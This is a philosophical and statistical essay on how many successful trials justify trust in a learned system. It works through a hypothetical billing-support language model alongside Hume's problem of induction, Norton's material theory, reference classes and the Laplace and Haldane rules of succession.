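# How many successful trials support a learned system's generalisations, and how to choose the reference class

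## What a record of successful trials is meant to show

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People rely on it when they trust a bridge, a medicine or a computer program because it has worked so far, and philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have argued over what, if anything, makes that trust reasonable. The argument has a practical use for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules a designer wrote. An engineer can often read a page of ordinary code and work out what it will do with a new input, but nobody can do this with much confidence for a large learned system. Much of the case for trusting one therefore rests on how many times people have used or tested it, and how many of those times it did what it should.

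In this invented example, a company uses a language model (a program that learned to produce text from a large body of writing) to answer customers' questions about their bills. The model has handled 3,000 conversations without a serious failure, such as telling a customer to pay a charge she does not owe. The conversations came from 300 customers, ten from each, and all took place on version 1 of the service. Thirty of the conversations were in Portuguese.

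Each conversation is a trial: one occasion on which somebody uses or tests the system and somebody judges the outcome. So the record is easy to state, 3,000 trials and 3,000 successes. It is less clear what it shows, because a manager who reads it might draw any of these conclusions:

- The next conversation will succeed.
- The next 3,000 conversations will all succeed.
- The failure probability is below a stated limit, say 1 in 1,000.
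- The system will never fail.

### How strong each conclusion is

One claim is stronger than another if it rules out more. "The system will never fail" rules out every failure, so it implies that the next 3,000 conversations will all succeed, which in turn implies that the next one will. The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. The next conversation could succeed and one of the 2,999 after it could fail, or all 3,000 could succeed and the 3,001st could fail.

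The failure probability is the chance that the system fails on one trial picked at random from a stated population of cases. The claim about it doesn't fit into this chain, because a rate doesn't determine what happens in any particular conversation. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations may fail on the very next one.

A model's probability of failure depends on the population of conversations as well as on the model. If the support model failed in one in ten Portuguese conversations and in no others, its failure probability would be 1 in 1,000 where 1% of conversations are in Portuguese, as in the record, and 1 in 20 where half are. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two users of the same program can face different probabilities of failure.

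The failure probability does determine how likely the other claims are, but calculating this requires assuming that the trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, and identically distributed if each has the same chance of failure. Zhao calls this assumption plausible for coin tosses as long as the mechanism is stable and each toss starts afresh. It is less plausible for the support model because each customer has ten conversations, and an unusual tariff that causes a failure once will probably cause another when the same customer returns. If the assumption holds and the failure probability is p, the next conversation succeeds with probability 1 − p, and the next n conversations all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, because the probabilities of independent events multiply.

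| Failure probability | Next conversation succeeds | Next 3,000 all succeed | Next 1,000,000 all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 74% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 97% | 0.005% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A manager who knows only that the failure probability per conversation is at most 1 in 1,000 can be very confident that the next conversation will succeed. She can't promise 3,000 conversations without a failure, because if the probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance of that is about 5%. To be 95% sure of 3,000 successes in a row, she would need a failure probability of at most about 1 in 58,000.

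Reliability engineers ask about runs of successes as well as success rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers the probability that software will handle a specified number of future demands correctly, given how it handled past ones. For language models, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), according to Zhao, defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a specified number of future tasks. The user decides what counts as a failure. Under this definition, "95% reliable" is a much more demanding claim when it covers 3,000 conversations than when it covers one.

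A claim about the rate also needs a second number, for how sure the assessor is. Zhao describes another invented billing service, which the company will accept only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. A 95% upper confidence bound is calculated by a procedure that gives a limit at or above the true rate in 95% of repetitions. The estimate for this service is 1.8% and the bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept it on this evidence, although nothing has shown that the true rate is above 2.5%.

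"Never" is ambiguous. It can mean that the model will not fail in any conversation it has before the company retires it. That would just be a longer run without failures, which a model with a small failure probability could achieve by luck. Or it can mean that the model would not fail in any conversation in the population. Engineers call such software fault-free, and only fault-free software has a failure probability of exactly zero.

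Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the two readings into one formula. Let F be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q the chance that it fails on a single demand if it does have faults. The probability that it survives n independent demands is then

F + (1 − F)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose an assessor gives the support model an even chance of being fault-free (F = 0.5) and sets q at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the next conversation succeeds is 99.95%. The chance that all of the next 3,000 succeed is about 52%, and for a million it is 50%, which is also the limit for longer runs. The part of the formula that covers faulty software shrinks towards zero as n grows, so confidence in a very long run depends almost entirely on F.

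Rushby and colleagues had aviation in mind, where F comes from examining requirements, specifications and code. An assessor has no obvious source for a comparable figure for a model whose behaviour nobody specified line by line. Even in aviation, Rushby and colleagues don't think certifiers need the lifetime claim at the outset. A type of airliner may make 100 million flights or more, against perhaps a thousand test flights before certification. They hypothesised that certifiers at first need confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet's operation, which then become evidence for the next six, and they proposed to put this hypothesis to certifiers.

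Software can also have many faults and still have a low failure probability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. If a product had dozens of such faults, the claim "the system will never fail" would be false, but the product's failure rate could still be well within any limit its buyers cared about.

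### The form of the inference

All four conclusions start from the same premise, that every observed conversation went well. Inferring "the next A will be B" or "all As are B" from "all observed As were B" is called enumerative induction. Here the As are billing conversations on version 1 of the service, and B means free of serious failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* treats the inference to the next case as the weaker form and calls it singular predictive inference. Bertrand Russell also separated the two forms. According to *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, he stated his principle of induction first for a single new instance and then, in modified form, for a general law.

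In *The Principles of Problematic Induction*, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1928) gave a finer division of the propositions that such arguments make probable: "all S's are P", "the next S will be P" and "a certain proportion of S's are P". These correspond to the claims that the system never fails, that the next conversation will succeed and that the failure probability is low. The clean run corresponds to his problem of a counter with a red and a white face: given the results of n throws, what is the probability of a stated number of reds in a further n′ throws? Broad took it as generally admitted that such premises support only conclusions in terms of probability, unless somebody can see a necessary connection between being S and being P. So each of the manager's conclusions can only be called probable, and the disagreement is over how probable each one is.

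A manager deciding whether to leave the model running for another quarter needs a conclusion about the next few thousand conversations, and may not need one about all conversations. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap, induction fundamentally goes from particular cases to other particular cases and doesn't need a general law in between.

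How probable a conclusion is after the trials depends partly on how probable it was before them. A prior is the set of probabilities that an assessor gives to the possible failure rates, or to rival hypotheses, before seeing the trials. Suppose one manager has seen three earlier services from the same supplier quote wrong balances in their first month, while her colleague has seen three run for years without trouble. They start from different priors, so they will draw different conclusions from the same log of 3,000 conversations unless it provides enough evidence to outweigh that difference. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the prior as representing an assessor's evidence-based beliefs about the failure probability before operational testing, so a hunch about the supplier would not be enough.

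### What the system has learned and what the assessor infers

A generalisation is a claim or a pattern of behaviour that extends from observed cases to unobserved ones. Both senses apply to a learned system, and they are easily confused. The support model generalises when it correctly handles a kind of disputed charge that was absent from its training data. An assessor generalises when she uses 3,000 clean conversations to draw a conclusion about the next one.

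Writers on machine learning disagree about how much of this to call induction. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), machine learning "is, in essence, automated induction". *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) argues instead that learning selects a hypothesis that fits the training set, and that the inductive step comes afterwards, when somebody extends that hypothesis to the general population. The disagreement is partly about terminology. On either account, anyone who applies the system to new cases relies on the fitted pattern holding there.

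Success on past trials doesn't always carry over to new cases. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) cites earlier work in which performance fell sharply after slight variations to medical images or a minimal alteration to a game. Those results date from 2017 and 2020, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems fail this way, but they show that a system can do well on the cases it was fitted to and badly on valid cases that look almost the same to a person.

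Whether the assessor's conclusion is true depends on what the system has learned. If the support model's way of handling duplicate charges fails for customers with two accounts, the prediction that the next conversation will succeed is likely to be false when such a customer writes in, however carefully the assessor counted. But even if the model has learned something that works everywhere, an assessor who has seen only five conversations has little ground for saying so.

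People also make the assessor's inference badly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) reports data on the human generalization function, which is how people who have seen a model answer one question revise their beliefs about where else it will succeed. These revisions were predictable, but they fit some models poorly, so when the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the tasks that people chose to give them. The study covered generalisations from a single question and pooled the participants, so it doesn't settle how well a careful assessor would do with 3,000 conversations. But it does show that improving a model doesn't guarantee that people will trust it in the right places. How far a count of successes supports a conclusion is a question about the assessor's inference. What the model has learned is one of the facts that make her conclusion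 true or false.

### Two open questions

A log of past conversations can't by itself justify conclusions about conversations that haven't happened. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson uses the name "Uniformity Principle" for the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that no reasoning could establish this assumption without circularity. Drawing a weaker conclusion doesn't avoid the problem. Broad (1920), in *The Relation Between Induction and Probability*, held that the laws of probability and the usual assumptions about equal chances would not justify a strong belief in a law "or even in a prediction for a few steps ahead". He thought that some further proposition about nature was necessary.

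The number of cases alone doesn't settle the matter either. Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a complete induction, while elsewhere "myriads of concurring instances" do very little (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the support service uses a fixed template that adds the company's address to every reply, one conversation is enough to show that the next reply will include it. Three thousand correct answers about bills give much weaker grounds for expecting the next answer to be correct.

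The reference class is the set of cases whose success rate an assessor uses to judge a particular case. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed rules for choosing one, and the choice matters even for a record with no failures. Suppose the next customer writes in Portuguese. The assessor can count her conversation as a billing conversation, a class with 3,000 successes, or as a Portuguese billing conversation, a class with 30. If the company has since moved to version 2, a strict assessor may say that none of these trials count. The observed success rate is 100% in both classes that contain trials, so the choice between them changes only the amount of evidence for that rate. A wider class, such as billing conversations handled by any language model, would include many more trials, and some of those would be failures.

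## The demand for a principle linking observed to unobserved cases

Inferring from 3,000 clean conversations that the next one will be clean is the kind of step David Hume questioned in 1748. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of his *Enquiry*, he used the example of bread, which had always nourished him. He could see its colour and feel its weight, but he couldn't observe what made it nourishing, which he called its secret powers. He had learned from experience only about the loaves he had eaten, at the times he ate them. He asked why that experience should tell him anything about another loaf, which might be similar only in appearance.

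Hume described a gap between the report that objects of a certain kind have always had a certain effect and the prediction that other objects which look similar will have similar effects. He agreed that people always infer the prediction from the report, and even that they may do so justly, but he asked to see the reasoning that connects the two. The manager of the support model is in much the same position. She can read what the model wrote in 3,000 conversations, but she can't see what in the model produced those answers.

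### Hume's dilemma

The missing reasoning would have to establish the uniformity principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Hume's argument in eight premises. Applied to the support model, they run like this:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, which means that it works by reason alone, or probable, which means that it draws on experience.
2. The inference from 3,000 clean conversations to the next one presupposes the uniformity principle.
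3. A demonstrative argument proves only claims that nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. Anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument proves it.
5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that principle.
6. An argument for a principle may not presuppose it, so no probable argument supports the uniformity principle either.
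7. If there is no argument for the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from the clean conversations to the next one.
8. If no chain of reasoning leads there, the inference is unjustified.

Hume argued that nature could change without contradiction, because we can easily imagine snow that tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in May. We can at least as easily imagine a model that answers 3,000 customers correctly and then quotes the next one a wrong balance.

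Suppose the manager argues that clean logs have been reliable evidence before, because other services usually kept working after 3,000 clean conversations. That record covers only past services. To apply it to this one, she has to assume that this service will resemble them. Her argument is circular because that is the kind of assumption she was trying to support.

She might say instead that 3,000 successes show a general ability to read bills, and that this ability will produce the next success. Hume considered a similar argument, from visible results to a hidden power, and called it the "same difficulty, couched in different terms". Even if the model has such an ability, the record doesn't establish that it extends to kinds of bill that were absent from the 3,000 conversations.

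Commentators disagree about whether Hume accepted the eighth premise. Some think he concluded only that no chain of reasoning produces the inference, and left open whether it is justified. He gave a psychological explanation of why people make it, which was that after they have seen two things together many times, custom or habit leads them to expect one when they see the other. He didn't recommend that people stop making such inferences, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

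### Why a hundred instances should count for more than one

Hume also asked why many similar instances should support a conclusion that one instance does not. Eggs look alike, yet nobody who has tasted one expects all of them to taste the same. People become confident only after a long run of uniform experience. Hume argued that if reason produced the conclusion, it would be as good after one instance as after a hundred, because the hundred are "nowise different from that single one". He said he could neither find nor imagine any reasoning that works from a hundred instances but not from one.

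An engineer can answer that repeated success makes luck a less likely explanation. If trials are i.i.d., a model with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 97% chance of getting through 30 conversations without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. So 3,000 conversations without a failure are good evidence against that failure rate, while 30 are hardly evidence at all.

The answer is correct given its assumptions. The calculation assumes that every conversation has the same chance of failure, and the prediction assumes that future conversations will have it too. Hume's challenge is to justify those assumptions. His argument implies that the number of conversations can't support the prediction by itself, but it is compatible with 3,000 conversations being better evidence than 30 once a linking assumption is granted. Exchangeability, a weaker assumption than a constant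 chance of failure, can also support the inference. It is the judgement that the order of the trials makes no difference to the probability of the results. Probability theory alone can't replace such assumptions. For example, an assessor who fixes the chance of success at 99% in advance, and treats the conversations as independent, will still put it at 99% after 3,000 successes.

Hume allowed that one case is sometimes enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage from his earlier *Treatise* in which a single experiment establishes a cause, provided that the experimenter has carefully removed all irrelevant circumstances. Hume thought such an experiment convinces people because they already believe, from "millions" of other experiments, that like objects in like circumstances always produce like effects. In his view, that general belief also comes from habit.

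According to Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Hume's argument got little attention in the nineteenth century. Bertrand Russell revived it in 1912 with the example of a chicken that a man feeds every day of its life until he wrings its neck. Russell wanted to separate two questions: whether past uniformities cause expectations, and whether there is any reasonable ground for giving weight to those expectations. On its last morning, the chicken expects to be fed because it has been fed every day until then.

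Another hundred feedings wouldn't have helped the chicken. Russell said that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to it, which here means roughly some knowledge of why farmers feed chickens. With that knowledge, the same record supports the opposite prediction, since each feeding brings the bird closer to a weight worth eating. The support model could be in a similar position. If the company replaces all its tariffs on 1 January and nobody updates the model, a clean record up to 31 December is a poor guide to its accuracy the following week.

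### Replies that defend induction in general

David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster accept that reason can't prove that the next case will be like the others, but they hold that an inference is justified if an argument shows its conclusion to be probable. They rely on inference to the best explanation, the rule that the hypothesis which best explains the evidence is probably true. A long regularity would be a strange coincidence if nothing produced it, so they infer a law that produces it and also covers the next case. In their view, inference to the best explanation is rational a priori, so its justification doesn't depend on experience and the argument isn't circular.

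Inference to the best explanation itself needs defending. Norton objects that philosophers have no agreed account of what an explanation is, let alone of which explanation is best, and that scientists often put deliberate falsehoods into their explanations to simplify them. If some further rule justifies inference to the best explanation, that rule needs justification too. For the support model, much depends on which explanation counts as best. The model may have had no serious failures because it learned to read bills, or because no customer has yet sent it a bill that it can't read. Both hypotheses account for the clean record, but they lead to different predictions about the next customer with an unusual tariff.

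Peter Strawson held that induction needs no justification of the kind Hume asked for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as holding that the problem rests on a conceptual misunderstanding. Giving weight to long experience is part of what people mean by "reasonable", so asking whether it is reasonable is a bit like asking whether the law is legal. On this view too, an inference can be justified without a chain of reasoning behind it. But the manager wants to know whether the next conversation is likely to go well, and she can't learn that from the meaning of "reasonable". Karl Popper made a related point using Russell's example of a person who, out of mental habit, doesn't follow the rules of induction. If the only thing in favour of those rules is that most minds work that way, we can't say why this person is irrational, only that he is unusual.

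Reliabilists also reject the demand for a chain of reasoning, but on different grounds. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. Job de Grefte (2020) concluded that reliabilists therefore have no problem of induction. James van Cleve (1984) went further, arguing from induction's record that most inductive inferences from true premises have had true conclusions, so most such inferences do. His argument requires giving up the ban on arguments that presuppose what they are meant to support.

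Wesley Salmon had already shown that such arguments provide little support, because they can also be made for bad methods. He imagined a crystal gazer who defends his method by looking into his crystal ball and announcing that crystal gazing will do well in future. Salmon also described a rule to expect the opposite of what has usually happened. This rule has usually failed, so applying it to its own record leads to the prediction that it will succeed next time. Norton adds that van Cleve's premise is probably false, because people are rather bad at induction without statistics and controlled studies to correct them.

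Hans Reichenbach agreed with Hume that neither reason nor experience can show that inductive conclusions are true. So he accepted the argument as far as it concerns reasons to believe the conclusion, and offered a justification of another kind, that induction is the right means to an end. His rule was to expect the observed frequency of a property to persist, within some margin of error, as the sequence of cases goes on. (He also had a rule for choosing the class in which to count, which belongs with the reference class problem.)

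The defence is that induction will work if any method can. Suppose the share of conversations that fail settles towards some value as the conversations continue. An assessor who keeps revising her estimate to match the observed share will then, by definition, eventually come as close to that value as she likes and stay there. If the share never settles, there is no value for any method to find.

Norton considers this the best available solution but still finds it unsatisfying. He compares its users to a drowning man who clutches at straws because he has nothing to lose. There is also a technical objection, which is that other rules have the same guarantee. One such rule is to add 100/n to the observed share of failures after n trials. After 3,000 clean conversations, it gives an estimate of 3.3%, where Reichenbach's rule gives zero. After a million clean conversations, the addition would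 be only 0.01%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The two rules agree in the long run, so Reichenbach's argument supports them equally, but they give different estimates after 3,000 conversations, which are all the manager has.

Popper accepted Hume's conclusion and restated the problem as a regress, in which supporting a principle of induction from experience requires a higher principle of induction, which requires a still higher one. He held that science doesn't need induction, because scientists propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them, and refutation is deductive. One wrong balance would refute "the model never quotes a wrong balance", and none of the 3,000 conversations contained one. But if those conversations were only failed attempts at refutation, they give the manager no more reason to expect success from this model than from an untested one. Salmon's general version of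 this objection was that science couldn't make predictions if it kept strictly to Popper's rules.

### Mill's question and Norton's local facts

All these writers discuss induction as if it were one thing, to be defended or abandoned as a whole. Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough when thousands give little support in other cases, which makes this view look doubtful. He wrote that whoever could answer that question "has solved the problem of induction". Hume's example of the eggs shows that the number of instances matters, but according to Mill the same number gives more support in some subjects than in others.

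Anyone who defends the rule "some As are B, therefore all As are B" has to address the demand for a principle linking observed to unobserved cases. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, argues that the rule has often served people well. People knew that salt preserves food long before they knew about the micro-organisms that salting destroys. But the rule contains no measure of how strongly the instances support the generalisation.

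Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, sets two inferences side by side:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Inferring the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples has exactly the same form as inferring the melting point of all wax from a few samples. Chemists rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, and textbooks print the result. The inference about wax is weak because bismuth is an element, while "wax" is a general name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which needn't melt at the same temperature.

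One could try to repair the rule by restricting it to cases where the As are uniform. But without mentioning bismuth or wax, it is hard to say what "uniform" means except that the rule works for the As. One could also require A and B to be natural kinds, divisions that exist in nature and weren't invented by people. But a common definition of natural kinds is that they are the kinds that support induction, so this repair is circular too. People have also tried it on Goodman's riddle, in which different generalisations fit the same observations.

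Norton concludes that there is no universal rule to repair. His slogan is that "all induction is local": each induction is licensed by a fact about its subject matter, which he calls its material postulate. For bismuth, the fact is that samples of an element generally agree in their physical properties. Some elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points, so the conclusion about bismuth is still only very likely.

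This denies Hume's premise that each induction presupposes the uniformity principle. Norton argues that no single principle could support every induction, because the world is uniform in some respects and not in others. A principle that applies everywhere has to be vague about which respects it means, so it supports no inference. A more specific principle fails wherever the world isn't uniform in the respects it specifies. Russell's later attempt at such a principle included a postulate that ruled out action at a distance. If all induction depended on that postulate, nobody could reason inductively in a universe where distant objects act on each other directly.

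In his later book *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton works through an example from Marie Curie's research. She had to process several tons of uranium ore residue and carry out several thousand crystallisations to get a few tenths of a gram of radium. In her 1903 dissertation she reported that crystals of radium chloride looked exactly like those of barium chloride. Ten years later Ernest Rutherford gave this as a general fact about radium salts, although chemists can have seen only a handful of examples.

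A handful was enough because chemists already knew, from a century of work on crystals, that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. There are exceptions, such as carbon, which occurs as both graphite and diamond, so the main risk was that radium chloride might have a second form. Curie's wording limited even that risk, because radium and barium are so similar chemically that any second form of the radium salt could be expected in the barium salt too, and the comparison would still hold.

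The choice of description mattered just as much, because the same few crystals can be good evidence for one generalisation and poor evidence for another. A crystal of table salt may be a perfect cube, but no chemist would infer that every salt crystal is a cube, and salt can form octahedra in a solution that contains urea. Chemists do infer that all salt crystals belong to the cubic system, a class that includes both shapes.

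On this view, the support model's address template is like bismuth, because anyone who knows how the template works knows the fact that licenses generalising from one reply to all of them. "Billing conversation" is more like "wax", since it covers simple balance questions, disputed charges and questions in Portuguese, which the model may handle differently. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* restates Norton's licences as local uniformity principles, each of which gives a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that the sample is representative of the target population. In these terms, the manager needs a reason to believe that these 3,000 conversations are representative of the ones to come.

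Norton advises controlling the risk by finding out more facts. The manager could check whether the model always takes balances from the same database, or which tariffs came up in the log. Further conversations would add evidence too, but if none involves a business tariff, she will learn little from them about business tariffs.

He also distinguishes whether an inference is good from whether anyone knows that it is, since a fact can license an inference without anybody being aware of it. People who salted their meat were reasoning well, though they couldn't have said why salt worked. A manager who trusts the support model might also be reasoning well, but she can't tell that from the log. If a regulator asks her to defend the decision, she will need to know the fact that licenses her inference.

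### The charge of regress

An obvious objection is that the licensing facts are themselves general. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element agree in their physical properties, so that induction needed its own licence, and so on. John Worrall (2010) argued that the chain must end in a first generalisation that nothing licenses. Thomas Kelly (2010) considered someone about to gain her first piece of inductive knowledge. She knows only particular observations and what follows from them deductively, and none of this seems able to license a step to anything general.

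Norton replies that people can begin with a hypothesis. They assume the fact they need and use it provisionally, but they must later find evidence for it. If they can't, they must give up the conclusions they drew with its help. He also denies that the chain leads to ever more general facts. His example is the conservation of energy, which Hermann von Helmholtz defended in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63 by going through falling weights, springs, heated gases, chemical reactions and electric batteries. Each of these cases rested on separate experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Tracing the support backwards leads from one ordinary piece of science to another, without ever requiring a grand principle about nature.

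The path sometimes returns to where it started. Since Einstein showed that mass and energy are equivalent, evidence for the conservation of one has also been evidence for the conservation of the other. Norton thinks such circles are harmless unless they lead to a contradiction or leave the answer undetermined. The crystal gazer's circle fails this test, because many incompatible methods could support themselves in the same way. Norton doubts that any human being was ever in the state of Kelly's imagined person. He also says that his theory concerns which propositions support which, not how people first came to believe them.

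This is a convincing account of how scientists defend particular inferences, but it is less clear that it answers Hume. A sceptic can accept the whole network of mutually supporting results and still ask why any of it should hold tomorrow, since all the evidence comes from the past. Elliott Sober (1988) had a view close to Norton's. He wrote that when we are asked why we expect the sun to rise, we cite a theory of planetary motion, not the uniformity of nature. But he thought that observations support a hypothesis only relative to a background theory, and that present observations alone can't sufficiently support any belief about the future. He concluded that Hume's scepticism still stands, even though Hume's argument for it fails. Norton answers that Sober was still assuming a hierarchy in which support must come from something more general. Perhaps he was, but the sceptic's question about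 the whole network doesn't seem to need that assumption.

The manager's more immediate difficulty is that nobody can give her a well-tested law about which billing conversations a language model will handle alike. Norton concedes that in a young science some hypotheses still lack support, so inductions that rely on them are only partly justified. Knowledge of why large learned systems succeed is much nearer to that stage than chemistry was in Curie's day. The manager can adopt the hypothesis that next quarter's conversations will be relevantly like the 3,000 in the log, but she then has to test it by comparing tariffs, languages and kinds of dispute as the new conversations come in. If the hypothesis fails, her count of 3,000 will still be correct, but she will need another reason to apply it to the new conversations.

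## How repeated successes raise probability, and on what assumptions

If the manager of the support model assumes that past and future conversations are alike in some stated way, she can calculate how much each success should raise her confidence. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the method in the eighteenth century. It lets her state the assumption exactly and work out what follows from it, but it doesn't answer Hume, because she still has to justify the assumption.

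### What one success does

Bayes' theorem relates the probability of a hypothesis h before some evidence e to its probability afterwards:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Here P(h | e) means the probability of h given e. Let h be "the model never fails" and e be "the first conversation succeeds". If h is true, e must be true, so P(e | h) = 1 and the right-hand side reduces to P(h) / P(e). Because P(e) is below 1, dividing by it gives a number larger than P(h), so the success raises the probability of h.

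The more the manager expects a success, the less it raises the probability of "never fails". Suppose she starts by giving "never fails" a probability of 1/2 and the first success a probability of 3/4. After that success, "never fails" has a probability of (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. If she then expects the second success with probability 8/9, it will raise "never fails" only to 3/4.

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, call this a common and seemingly compelling argument for probabilistic induction. But a success doesn't raise the probability of h if the manager was already certain it would happen, so that P(e) = 1, or if she gave h a probability of zero, which no number of successes can raise. According to *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020), Karl Popper believed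 that general laws do have a prior probability of zero, and used this to argue against basing induction on probability. He also pointed out that evidence raises the probability of every rival hypothesis that entails it by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking by probability.

### Laplace's rule of succession

To get numbers out of the theorem, the manager needs a probability for each success. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, θ, and that the trials are independent once θ is fixed. He also assumed a uniform prior, in which θ is as likely to lie in any interval between 0 and 1 as in any other interval of the same width. His rule follows in a few steps:

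1. For a known θ, the probability of n successes in a row is θⁿ.
2. The average of θⁿ over all values from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), so this is the probability of n successes when θ is unknown.
3. By the same calculation, the probability of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2).
4. The probability that the next trial succeeds, given n successes so far, is the result of step 3 divided by the result of step 2, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

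The probability that the next m trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), by the same reasoning.

For the support model, n is 3,000. The next conversation succeeds with probability 3001/3002, or 99.97%. The probability that the next 3,000 conversations all succeed is only 3001/6001, or about one half, and for the next million it is 0.3%. This probability approaches zero as m grows, so the probability that the model never fails is zero. It was also zero before the first conversation, because a uniform prior gives no weight to any single value of θ, including θ = 1. On the same assumptions, the manager can be 95% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, even though she has only about an even chance of seeing another 3,000 conversations without a failure.

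Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He took history to have begun 5,000 years earlier, counted 1,826,213 sunrises since then, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. People have often mocked this calculation, but Laplace didn't think anyone who knew some astronomy should use these odds. Martin and colleagues quote his next remark, that the number would be "incomparably greater" for somebody who understood the principle that regulates days and seasons and who saw that nothing at present could stop the sun.

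Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's theory in England, was similarly careful. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote his 1847 example, in which someone has examined 100 instances, all alike, and 1,000 remain. The odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being like the first 100. De Morgan admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions", but explained that the rule gives only a minimum probability, for a person who knows nothing except the count, and that other knowledge can raise it. For a deployed system, other knowledge can also lower the probability, such as news of an upcoming tariff change.

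It is also doubtful whether a uniform prior represents knowing nothing. Lee (2020), in *Resolving the induction problem*, cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes's interpretation that it is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure, which makes it less surprising that the rule excludes "never fails". Harold Jeffreys proposed another prior that statisticians use when they have no information. It gives the next success a probability of (n + ½)/(n + 1). After 3,000 successes, the chance that the next conversation fails is 1 in 3,002 with the uniform prior and 1 in 6,002 with Jeffreys's, so the same data give one estimate about twice the other. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* calls assessing how possible the different cases are "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

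The choice matters most when there are few trials. After a single success, Laplace's rule already gives the next one a probability of 2/3. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay in 1763, thought that a first observation shows only that an event can happen, and that people have reason to expect it again only once it has recurred.

### Giving "never fails" some prior weight

Jeffreys wrote in 1939 that the low probability Laplace's rule gives to long runs "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". He and Dorothy Wrinch had argued in 1921 that a general law should have its own share of the prior probability. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, in 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane became the first to turn this idea into a definite alternative to Laplace's rule.

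Haldane's setup, applied to the support model, gives a probability of one half to "never fails" and spreads the other half evenly over the values of θ, as Laplace did. If the model never fails, n successes in a row were certain. If it can fail, they had a probability of 1/(n + 1). The successes are therefore n + 1 times as probable if the model never fails, and the odds on "never fails" go from even to n + 1 to 1. As a probability, that is

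(n + 1)/(n + 2).

This looks like Laplace's rule, but Laplace's formula is for the next success, and this one is for the claim that every future trial will succeed. To get the probability of the next success in Haldane's setup, the manager has to average over the two possibilities. The next conversation succeeds for certain if the model never fails, and with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it can fail. The average is

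(n + 1)/(n + 2) × 1 + 1/(n + 2) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) = (n + 1)(n + 3)/(n + 2)².

These formulas are easy to mix up. The abstract of the paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues gives the longer formula as the probability of the general law, but their derivation shows that it is the probability of the next success. Lee, who credits the same setup to Jeffreys, assigns the formulas correctly.

After 3,000 successes, the probability that the system never fails is 3001/3002, whereas under Laplace's rule it was zero. The chance that the next conversation fails is about 1 in 9 million, compared with 1 in 3,002 under Laplace's rule. The chance that the next 3,000 conversations all succeed is 99.98%.

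Jeffreys's 1933 rule was for a finite population, such as all the conversations the company will ever have. He gave a third of the prior to "all succeed", a third to "all fail" and a third to a mixture. The first success rules out "all fail", and the other two hypotheses started with equal weight, so the result is essentially Haldane's. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider giving a half to the mixture and a quarter to each extreme. The probability that the next trial succeeds is then (n + 1)(n + 4)/((n + 2)(n + 3)), so after 3,000 successes the chance that the next trial fails is about 1 in 4.5 million.

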